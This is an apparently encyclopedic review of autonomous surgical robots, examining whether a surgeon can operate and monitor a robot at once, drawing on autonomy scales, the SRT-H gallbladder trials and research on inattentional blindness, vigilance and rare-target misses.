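# Surgical robots and the surgeon who must both operate and monitor

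## Surgical robots and the surgeon's two tasks

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. The first one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale, in 1993, was AESOP, an arm that positioned the surgeon's camera. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with the best-known model, the da Vinci, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves them. A few carry out part of an operation by themselves, and many research groups are trying to make that part larger.

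A surgeon who uses an autonomous robot remains responsible for it. The surgeon must monitor the robot and step in when it errs, sometimes while also operating. Can one person do both? If not, does adding a second person to monitor the robot cancel out its benefit, and who is accountable when a patient is harmed?

### How surgeon and robot divide the work

A teleoperated robot moves only as the surgeon's hands direct it. With the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console apart from the patient, views a three-dimensional picture from the endoscope (a camera on a thin tube that enters through a small cut) and moves two hand controllers. The robot's arms reproduce these hand movements inside the body, and foot pedals reposition the camera. Unless there is a mechanical fault, a blade strays only because the surgeon moved it while watching it, so monitoring the robot is not a separate task.

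An independent robot carries out a planned step by itself. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, describe a commercially available example, the TSolution One, which prepares bone for an artificial hip or knee. Its software produces a plan for the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon reviews. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon, hands idle, watches a monitor and the cutting tool. Some dental robots work similarly. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, the most automated of them reach the implant site and drill along the planned path under a clinician's continuous supervision. This supervision matters because the machines have limited sensing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, note that commercial knee robots mostly follow paths fixed in advance and have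 limited ability to register changes during the operation, so if the plan stops matching the bone, the surgeon will probably be the one to notice.

A robot assistant does a supporting task by itself while the surgeon operates. On the Senhance, a console-driven robot from Asensus Surgical, software can steer the camera that supplies the surgeon's view while the surgeon drives the instruments. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, built an experimental camera assistant that responds to the surgeon's requests. On a phantom, a physical model that stands in for the patient, it carried out the focus, overview and stop commands every time. It succeeded in 80% of attempts to find or follow an instrument's tip and in half of attempts to level the horizon.

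A robotic camera assistant is easy to monitor because a tilted picture fills the screen the surgeon is already watching. A robot that grips or pulls tissue at the edge of the picture is harder to monitor, and researchers are building those too. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports tests of such a robot in a simulated gallbladder removal, where its tasks included lifting the liver out of the way and keeping tissue taut during dissection. The robot took the place of a human team member, and the same surgeon also worked with human assistants of three skill levels.

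### Levels of autonomy

Engineers rank surgical robots by level of autonomy, a scale from 0 to 5 that measures how much of a task the robot does without the surgeon. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* traces the scale to a proposal by Yang and colleagues. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* describes the levels roughly as follows. Lee and colleagues classified the examples at Levels 1 to 3.

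| Level | Name | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon uses manual tools | Ordinary keyhole surgery |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's full control | da Vinci |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task on instruction | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Plans a task and carries it out under the surgeon's oversight | TSolution One |
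| 4 | High autonomy | Plans and executes sequences with minimal human input | None in clinical use |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs entire procedures | None in clinical use |

(The name of Level 1 is unfortunate. The da Vinci gives "robot assistance" in the sense of the scale, but it is no robot assistant, because it does nothing by itself.)

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases up to December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The Level 3 machines mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplant. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data in their FDA documents, including all three at Level 3.

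Other authors use the same numbers differently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the machine, not the hand, removes the tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. A surgeon who watches a bone mill has the same job whether the mill is at Level 3 or Level 4, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem.

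The scale also leaves out what else the surgeon is doing, which is a more serious defect for the question of divided attention. Lee and colleagues place both the AquaBeam and the Senhance at Level 2. The surgeon can give the AquaBeam's jet full attention while it runs, but is busy operating while the Senhance's software steers the camera.

An international technical report on medical robots, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. Either the person or the machine can perform each function. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) proposes an assistant at Levels 2 to 3 that would track the tissue, the tools and its own uncertainty. The surgeon could override it at any moment but would have to decide when, so even this design leaves the surgeon with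 part of the monitoring.

### What robots have done to soft tissue

Machines already remove soft tissue without a surgeon guiding each movement. The AquaBeam robot, which the FDA first cleared in 2017, uses a water jet to remove prostate tissue along a treatment map the surgeon has completed. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence, as Gumbs and colleagues describe. In both cases the plan is fixed before the machine starts, and at least in eye surgery, the organ is held in place.

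In the abdomen, where organs slide, stretch and bleed, the evidence comes from animals. In 2016 a robot called STAR sewed pig intestine together under supervision, with more consistent stitches than surgeons made by hand. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence for this kind of surgery predominantly preclinical, referring to this result among others. This report cites no work in which a robot completed an abdominal operation on a patient by itself.

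Yee and colleagues went beyond single stitches. They recorded surgeons removing the appendix from live rabbits, trained a program on 849 such demonstrations, and let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits. It finished the operation in three. A surgeon had to press a key to tell the program which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognize the phase from video failed with the endoscope used on live animals. The researchers therefore say the system is not fully autonomous. By contrast, surgeons teleoperated the humanoid robots throughout the operations in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), as Outlook Business' *Who Is 'Surgie'?* makes clear.

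### SRT-H and the gallbladder

The experiment closest to the surgeon's own work is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, July 2025), in which a team led from Johns Hopkins University assigned a robot one phase of a gallbladder removal. The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. Two tubes run to it, the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. The surgeon must close both with clips and cut them before removing the gallbladder.

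The team divided this phase into 17 tasks, which *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places a clip low on the left-hand tube, usually the duct, and returns the clip applier to a home position for a new clip. It places a second clip next to the first and a third near the top, returning after each. Then it cuts the tube and returns once more. That makes nine tasks, and the remaining eight repeat the clipping and cutting on the right-hand tube.

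Two programs control the robot. The upper one reads the camera images and issues an instruction in words, and the lower one turns that instruction into movements. The instruction is either the next task or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer, and the upper program sets a flag that determines which of them the lower program follows. Two research assistants without clinical roles, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the training data on 34 pig gallbladders. The data consist of about 13,000 normal demonstrations and 5,000 that started from a deliberately bad position and showed how to recover from it.

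Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders that were new to it. It completed the phase on all eight without human intervention, but made mistakes along the way. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the gripper missing the gallbladder, the clip applier overshooting, and the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once. In each video, the upper program issued a correction and the robot recovered.

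The robot succeeded in all eight trials, but eight is a small sample. A robot that failed in 31% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.69 to the eighth power is roughly 0.05), so the trials cannot rule out a failure rate that no hospital would accept. The organs had also been removed from the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or circulation. In one test the team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot coped with the changed appearance, but the dye did not reproduce the flow of blood from a torn artery.

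People had also done much of the difficult work beforehand, at least on the training organs, whose preparation Hansen and colleagues describe. They dissected the tissue until both tubes stood clear, and a third robot arm held the organ still. They excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Hansen and colleagues do not say whether the same rule applied to the eight test organs. This matters because a clip is presumably most likely to be misplaced where tubes cross or branch.

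The phase SRT-H performs is also a modest part of the operation. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) lists 11 steps in a robotic gallbladder removal, and SRT-H covers three of them: clipping the duct, clipping the artery and dividing both. Exposing the area and isolating the duct and artery come earlier, and detaching the gallbladder from the liver comes later. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes separate work that automated dissection on pig livers outside the body. No surgeon was operating alongside SRT-H in its trials, so they don't show whether a surgeon could monitor it while operating.

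### Operating, monitoring, supervising

A surgeon working with a robot may operate, monitor the robot, or do both, and discussions of robotic surgery often conflate these tasks. Operating means carrying out surgical actions oneself, by hand or through a console. Monitoring means following the robot closely enough to notice an error in time to act on it. How closely the surgeon must watch depends on how fast the robot can do damage, so occasional glances may not be enough.

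A supervising surgeon has a duty to choose the robot, instruct it, monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. Legal problems begin when the surgeon stops monitoring the robot to watch another part of the operation, because the surgeon is still responsible for supervising it.

In a takeover, the surgeon stops the robot and continues the task without it. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent, a program that plans and acts over many steps, steered an injection into a live mouse's brain. A veterinarian approved each irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors. If the veterinarian had used the switch with the needle already in the brain, the needle would have stopped, but someone would still have had to remove it.

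### The dilemma

Suppose that a surgeon is removing a gallbladder with a robot assistant that holds tissue and places clips by itself. This hypothetical robot combines the clipping that SRT-H did on dead tissue with the tissue-holding that other researchers have tried in simulation. The surgeon has freed the cystic duct and is now dissecting around the cystic artery, watching the tip of the dissecting instrument. Nearby in the same picture, the robot closes a clip on the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct. The common bile duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine, so the bile will back up unless someone notices the mistake.

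Was the surgeon at fault? The difficulty, which comes from an argument in Swiss criminal law about how much watching a surgeon owes, rests on five premises:

1. The surgeon must monitor the robot closely enough to prevent harm.
2. The surgeon has other work to do meanwhile.
3. Nobody can do both with the care each needs.
4. Nobody is at fault for failing to do what no careful person could do.
5. An assistant hired to monitor the robot costs what the robot was meant to save.

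If the first three premises are true, the surgeon in the example was bound either to dissect less well near the artery or to leave the clip unwatched. Under premise 4, the surgeon is then not to blame for what happened with the clip, despite having a duty under premise 1 to prevent it, and there may be nobody else for the injured patient to blame. The obvious solution would be to have a second person monitor the robot, but under premise 5 that defeats the point of buying it.

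The premises do not fit every robot. The argument does not apply to a teleoperated robot, because operating it and watching it are the same activity. Premise 2 is doubtful for an independent robot such as a bone mill, since the surgeon beside it has little to do except watch, though watching for a long time may cause other problems. The argument does apply to robot assistants, and most strongly to one that can injure the patient in a place where the surgeon is not looking. The assistants now on the market mostly move cameras, so for now the argument mainly concerns machines that laboratories are still testing.

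Premise 3 is a claim about human attention that experiments can check, but it doesn't distinguish between doing two tasks at once and alternating between them. Perhaps nobody can dissect and monitor at the same moment, but the surgeon could lift the dissector away while the robot places each clip, watch the clip close, and then resume dissecting. During those seconds premise 2 is false, because the robot is working independently rather than assisting. These pauses take time, and if the robot needs watching often enough, the surgeon might as well place the clips by hand. Premise 5 depends on a similar calculation, and on what the robot was supposed to save. Hansen and colleagues justify their work by a projected shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons in the United States by 2030, and a robot that needed a second surgeon to watch it would not ease that shortage.

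This problem has three possible solutions. Designers can reduce what the surgeon must monitor, for instance by making the robot wait for permission before it does anything irreversible. Yee and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their robot, which could switch on its cutting current only when five conditions held, including a closed jaw on the cutting instrument and an interlock for the human operator. Hospitals can add a person to watch the robot and accept the cost, in the hope that premise 5 exaggerates it. Or the law can relax premise 1 and let the surgeon rely on the robot, much as surgeons already rely on the human assistant who holds the tissue, and intervene only when there is some sign of trouble.

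## The limits of the surgeon's attention

According to Premise 3, nobody can both operate and monitor a robot with the care each task needs. Whether this is true depends on the robot. A surgeon who drives a teleoperated robot attentively has already done most of the monitoring. With a robot assistant, the surgeon must follow two sets of instruments but controls only one. An independent robot leaves the surgeon free to watch, but psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen.

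### At the console

A surgeon at a da Vinci console sees almost nothing except the camera's picture. Clanahan and Awad (2023), in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?*, write that a surgeon in this "head-in" position cannot see robot arms collide outside the patient or read the monitors that track the patient's circulation, and may not notice that a colleague has left to fetch equipment. To check any of this, the surgeon has to come out of the console and interrupt the operation.

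Even with a teleoperated robot, a surgeon who is operating can monitor only what the camera shows. This is probably tolerable, because the arms outside the patient move only when the surgeon's hands do, and a colleague at the bedside can call out a warning. If an arm moved by itself, the surgeon would not even have their own hand movements as a clue that it was moving.

Console work may also have advantages for attention. *Embedding robotic surgery into routine practice and impacts on communication* (Randell, Honey and colleagues, 2016) draws on the views of surgical teams in 228 papers and 34 websites. These teams thought that separation from the patient could make the surgeon less aware of the room, but that sitting comfortably could reduce stress and tiredness and so improve decisions. Randell and colleagues collected these opinions to test them later, so the opinions do not show how large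 either effect is.

### One pair of eyes

Two tasks interfere when they draw on the same limited capacity at the same moment. Most people can walk and talk at once because the two have little in common, but dissecting near an artery and checking where a robot puts a clip both require sharp vision and decisions. Sharp vision covers only the small area at which the eyes are pointing, so a surgeon looking at the tip of the dissector sees a clip applier elsewhere in the picture only coarsely. When two events call for a decision at nearly the same time, people tend to finish choosing a response to the first before they start on the second, so the second response comes late.

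Divided attention may slow surgeons down rather than cause errors. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery*, a review, cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which people took 30% to 40% longer to complete simulated keyhole tasks when distracted. According to the review, robotic guidance for spinal screws also makes the surgeon look away from the patient to a separate screen, as older navigation systems do.

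Checking a machine can take more effort than the machine saves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when its operator had a computer's help. The operator still made the decisions, so checking the computer was extra work. A surgeon who distrusts a robot assistant could end up in the same position, deciding where each clip should go and then watching the robot place it.

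The surgeon could instead alternate between the tasks, as the previous section suggested, but how well this works depends on what the robot does. Eight of SRT-H's 17 tasks are clips or cuts, which are the hardest steps to undo. A surgeon who knew the sequence could dissect between them and look up only for those eight. A surgeon whose robot holds tissue taut has no such schedule, because the robot can tear the tissue at any moment while it is pulling. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for robots that act in separate, announced steps than for robots that act continuously.

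### Missing what is in plain sight

Research on inattentional blindness suggests that a surgeon who is busy operating may not notice a problem with the robot, even if something goes badly wrong. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to a task. In the best-known demonstration, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

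Surgeons can also miss things they aren't looking for. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary picture, and the other fifteen saw an overlay that outlined hidden structures such as the carotid arteries and the optic nerves. The cadaver also contained two things the participants hadn't been told about: a loose screw, and an exposed optic nerve hanging in the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it.

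Hults and colleagues report that 12 of the 17 surgeons with the ordinary picture noticed the screw, the exposed nerve or both. Of the 15 with the overlay, one noticed the screw and none noticed the nerve, though this group steered more accurately. These counts are generous because they include surgeons who remembered the object only when the researchers asked about it specifically. Four of the 32 said yes when asked simply whether they had seen anything unusual.

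One possible solution is to move the guidance off the surgeon's view. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* suggests placing it alongside, since overlays distract even when they line up perfectly with the anatomy. In a second experiment by Dixon's group, with 50 participants, 15 of the 25 who had the guidance on a separate monitor noticed the screw, compared with 8 of the 25 who had the overlay. Only one of the 50 noticed the exposed nerve. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, the participants were 50 medical students and junior doctors new to endoscopy, and the unexpected object was a surgical clip. Nine of the ten without guidance noticed it, compared with 14 of the 40 with guidance. Those who had the guidance on a separate screen did no better than the others who had it. The groups of ten are too small for fine comparisons,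 but the results suggest that the problem is less what the overlay covers than having a second thing to attend to.

An overlay is not a robot. A closer parallel comes from an experiment in which 73 surgeons and surgical residents, with an average of eight years' experience since qualifying, watched a video of a robotic kidney operation. Some of them had to count the movements of two instruments, and the others only had to watch. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the center. Hults and colleagues report how many people noticed each:

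| Viewer's task | Noticed the swab at the edge | Noticed the suture in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Count instrument movements | 3 of 39 (8%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Watch only | 16 of 34 (47%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |

In this experiment, the counting task made people significantly less likely to notice swabs, but only at the edge of the picture. Overlays made no significant difference. If the same is true of robots, a surgeon absorbed in dissection would probably notice a robot's mistake next to the dissector but miss one at the edge, where a robot that holds tissue out of the way works. A simple precaution would be to have the robot carry out dangerous steps only near the center of the surgeon's view.

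There are several reasons not to apply the 8% directly to surgeons using robots. The participants were watching a video, so no patient depended on them. A robot also moves, which attracts the eye more than a still swab does. Most importantly, nobody had told the participants to look out for swabs, while a supervising surgeon knows that the robot may err. Hults and colleagues insist on this distinction. People who expect that something might appear set aside some attention for it, so the task becomes one of divided attention.

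The distinction matters for premise 3, which says that *nobody* can do both tasks. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between people's cognitive abilities and whether they notice unexpected objects. If that holds for surgeons, a hospital could not solve the problem by choosing surgeons with better attention. But performance under divided attention does vary with ability, and experience probably helps. So "nobody" may be right about the kinds of error the surgeon had no reason to anticipate, but too strong about errors the surgeon was watching for, such as a clip on the wrong duct.

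People can also fail to notice what they are looking at. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues also describe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. A console that recorded where the surgeon was looking could therefore prove that the surgeon had looked at the robot, but not that the surgeon had noticed what it was doing.

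### Evidence that robot assistants lighten the load

People who have worked with a robot assistant report that it makes their work easier, even though these results make such assistants sound like a bad idea. The most detailed evidence comes from *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022). A human assistant at the bedside usually keeps the view clear of blood. Newer suction tools let the surgeon do this from the console, which gives the surgeon one more task. Barragan and colleagues gave that task to a robot.

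The experiment used a first-generation da Vinci with open research software. Students passed a needle through a practice model while its cavity filled with imitation blood. Each student worked under two conditions. In one, the student controlled the suction tool and tapped a pedal to switch between it and the two main instruments. In the other, the robot controlled the suction tool by itself, finding pools of blood in the camera image and moving the tool in a straight line to the largest. The paper reports eight students in one place and ten in another.

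| Measure | Student controls suction | Robot controls suction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 486 seconds | 334 seconds |
| Workload as the students rated it (out of 60) | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Time the first main instrument stood idle | 48% | 21% |
| Workload index from brain and eye signals (0 to 1) | 0.585 | 0.527 |

The workload ratings come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people score effort, frustration, their own performance, and mental, physical and time demands. All six scores improved when the robot did the suction. The difference in the last row of the table, however, is small enough to be due to chance. Barragan and colleagues suspect that the robot created new demands, since its tool sometimes blocked the view.

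This is evidence against a strong version of premise 3. People worked alongside a robot that moved by itself in the same small space, and they worked faster. The amount of blood in view was about the same in both conditions, so suction was no worse when they worked faster.

However, Barragan and colleagues did not measure whether the students noticed the robot's errors. They planted no errors and did not report how many the students caught or missed. The students could take back control of the suction tool but rarely did, which could mean either that the robot seldom needed correcting or that they had stopped checking it. Poor aim also does little harm when suctioning a practice model, where it leaves some blood behind, whereas a poorly aimed clip can block a duct. The study compared the robot with students doing the suction themselves, and a surgeon who has a human assistant for that task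 would have less to gain.

The robot started when software estimated, from scalp electrodes and eye-tracking glasses, that the student was under high mental load, not when blood appeared. This is sensible if the aim is to relieve an overloaded surgeon, but it means the robot begins to move when the surgeon has the least attention to spare for it. Barragan and colleagues displayed the robot's next target in the student's view, which helps the student avoid collisions but is also one more thing to look at.

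More recent work has mostly measured the same kinds of outcomes. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous assistants, lists experiments that found shorter completion times, lower workload or greater confidence among users. In one, users were most confident when software steered the camera. Confidence is weak evidence of good supervision, though, because a person who trusts the robot too much would also report it.

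Not every assistant lowers the workload. *AutoCam* (2025) describes an extra camera that moves by itself to give the surgeon a second view. Six people guided an instrument along a wire using the ordinary endoscope alone, with a fixed second camera, and with the self-moving one. Their questionnaire answers showed no significant differences in workload. The self-moving camera scored somewhat better on physical and time demands and worse on frustration, but six participants are too few to support firm conclusions.

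To test premise 3 directly, researchers would have surgeons dissect while a robot assistant beside them made known mistakes at a known rate, and would count how many the surgeons caught in time. Neither the suction study nor AutoCam did this. Until someone does, the argument that surgeons would miss a robot assistant's mistakes depends on experiments with overlays, videos and scans, while only measures of speed and comfort support the view that they would cope.

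### Watching and doing nothing else

The surgeon beside a bone mill does not have this problem, because monitoring is the only task. But monitoring a machine gets harder the longer it lasts. Psychologists call the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied it after radar operators in the Second World War began to miss signals late in their watches. *Beyond detection rate* describes his clock task, in which people watched a moving clock hand for rare irregularities and caught fewer of them as time went on.

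Estimates of how fast attention declines depend on the task. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the decline in Mackworth's two-hour task was most marked after 30 minutes, but later researchers saw it within five minutes in more demanding tasks. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15. The decline is also steeper when the signals are brief, as a slip lasting one second would be.

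Bainbridge, who was writing about power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, thought that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults at all. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study with a less drastic result, in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. A surgeon whose detection fell by that much would monitor less well than at the start, but would be far from useless. If the robot's cut is short, the vigilance decrement may hardly matter.

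Researchers also disagree about why attention declines, which affects what a hospital should do. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes two families of theory: one holds that sustained attention is hard work that uses up mental resources, the other that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. If the first is right, the surgeon needs rest and should do as little as possible besides watching. If the second is right, it might help to give the surgeon something to do, such as approving each stage of the cut. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* divides the theories in much the same way, so the dispute appears to be unresolved.

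Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. People easily confuse it with the vigilance decrement, which builds up within one watch and may ease after a break, whereas complacency builds up over months of uneventful operations and persists even when the surgeon is well rested. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. She added that making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

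Some complacency may be reasonable. Suppose that a robot has placed hundreds of clips correctly and that the surgeon's own dissection is the riskier part of the operation. Watching the robot then takes attention away from the dissection, where it would prevent more harm. A surgeon who checked the robot as often on the five-hundredth clip as on the first would follow premise 1 exactly, but might serve the patient less well.

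### When errors are rare

Even rested, conscientious observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

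People miss targets much more often when the targets are rarer still. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

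Phone games and laboratory images differ greatly from surgery, and some of these misses may be trivial. In one laboratory experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether professionals show the same effect in their real jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not recognize the inserted cases. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read during that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

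One half of the experiment took place in the clinic and the other in a laboratory, so the two differed in more than how common cancer was. But the radiologists missed cancers more often in the clinic, where they presumably cared more because they took the patients to be real. All six readers in the later laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. This is the best evidence here that expertise does not protect clinicians from such misses.

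People miss more targets when targets are rare because they become more inclined to decide that a target is nothing, although they can still see it about as well as before. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, separating how well people tell targets from everything else from how much evidence they want before reporting one. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change reliably. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. There were also signs that small studies with large effects are over-represented, so 1.8 is probably too high.

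A surgeon watching a robot might see a clip applier approach an odd-looking duct, feel a moment's doubt and dismiss it because the robot has been right every other time. SRT-H's ability to correct its own mistakes would make this worse. A surgeon who had watched it recover many times would soon learn to wait for it to correct itself, and would presumably wait even when it failed to do so.

Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right. They warn that such experiments may exaggerate the problem for jobs like radiology, where the answer may come late or never. Supervising a surgical robot is probably closer to the experiments, since the surgeon can usually see within seconds that a clip has gone where it should. But a clip mistakenly placed on the common bile duct may look right at the time, and the surgeon then learns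 the wrong lesson from it.

If the problem is reluctance, hospitals might be able to train surgeons out of it, but the results so far are discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a related remedy, in which experimenters add targets they know are there. A surgeon could spend ten minutes before an operation on a simulator whose robot errs often, since nobody can plant errors in a patient. We don't know whether the effect would carry over to the operation. The practice would probably also lead the surgeon to stop the robot unnecessarily more often, and each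 such stop takes time and may carry risks of its own.

Errors should be easier to catch in robot supervision than in these search tasks, because the surgeon knows where to look. A radiologist has to search a whole image for something that could be anywhere, while a surgeon who knows that the robot is about to clip the cystic duct only has to check one thing in one place. The surgeon will still expect the clip to be fine, though.

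### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, combined these problems into a general argument. Engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare faults, so the engineers add an alarm, and the operator then has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

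She then considered what the operator is supposed to check. The machine is used because it does the job better than a person. If it also takes more into account than a person can, and decides faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly argue that direct supervision of current AI systems is impossible because they act faster than people can react.

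The argument fits a bone mill better than a clipping robot. Hospitals buy the mill because it cuts more precisely than a hand, so a surgeon cannot tell without a measuring instrument whether a cut is slightly off. The surgeon can still notice gross failures, such as a leg that has shifted. With a clipping robot, a surgeon can see which duct the clip is on without following the robot's calculations, and may well judge this better than the robot does, so the main risk is that the surgeon isn't looking.

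Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and she recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously. For a surgical robot, this might mean freezing and sounding an alarm after a second failed attempt instead of trying a third time without alerting the surgeon. The surgeon would then have less need to watch for faults, but would still need the time and skill to correct them after an alarm. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it.

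People often summarize her argument as saying that the more reliable the machine, the worse placed its human supervisor. A rough calculation shows what this implies for the patient. The number of errors that get past the surgeon is the number the robot makes multiplied by the share the surgeon misses. The calculation compares a robot that makes ten errors in 1,000 steps with one that makes a single error. These error rates are invented, but the shares missed come from the search experiments above.

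| Robot | Errors per 1,000 steps | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors that get past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable, with the miss rate from Wolfe and colleagues | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |
| Less reliable, with the miss rate from the airport game | 10 | 8% | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| More reliable, with the miss rate from the airport game | 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With the miss rate from Wolfe and colleagues, switching to the better robot cuts the errors that reach the patient from 3 to 0.73, or by about three-quarters. With the miss rates from the game, a robot that is ten times as reliable makes the patient barely any safer, because the surgeon's lapses cancel almost all of the gain. The second result is probably too pessimistic. The 8% is an average for all items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and many appeared much more often, so players would have missed more than 8% of the items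 that appeared exactly 1% of the time. Either way, the patient is no worse off with the better robot, but the surgeon goes from catching at least seven errors to catching about a quarter of one.

These figures also assume that the surgeon is doing nothing else. If a surgeon missed robot errors while dissecting as often as the viewers missed the swab while counting, 9.2 of the less reliable robot's ten errors would go unnoticed. A surgeon who knows that the robot may err would probably miss fewer.

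If each of SRT-H's 17 tasks counts as one step, the more reliable robot would make an error in about one gallbladder operation in 59. A surgeon who caught 27% of those errors would have to monitor the robot through nearly 220 operations for each error caught. In all of them, the surgeon would have less attention for the dissection near the artery, where a lapse can also injure the patient.

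## Stepping in when the robot goes wrong

A surgeon who notices a robot's error still needs time to respond. Under Premise 1, the surgeon must monitor closely enough to prevent harm, but some errors happen too fast for anyone to react, however closely they are watching.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a robot assistant is holding the gallbladder aside and starts to pull too hard. The surgeon must first notice a change, such as tissue turning pale at the edge of the picture. The surgeon must then work out the cause, since their own dissection might have had the same effect. Next, the surgeon decides whether to stop the robot and, if so, stops it, for instance by pressing a pedal. The robot takes a moment to stop. Finally, the surgeon has to continue without it, starting with the tissue it is still gripping.

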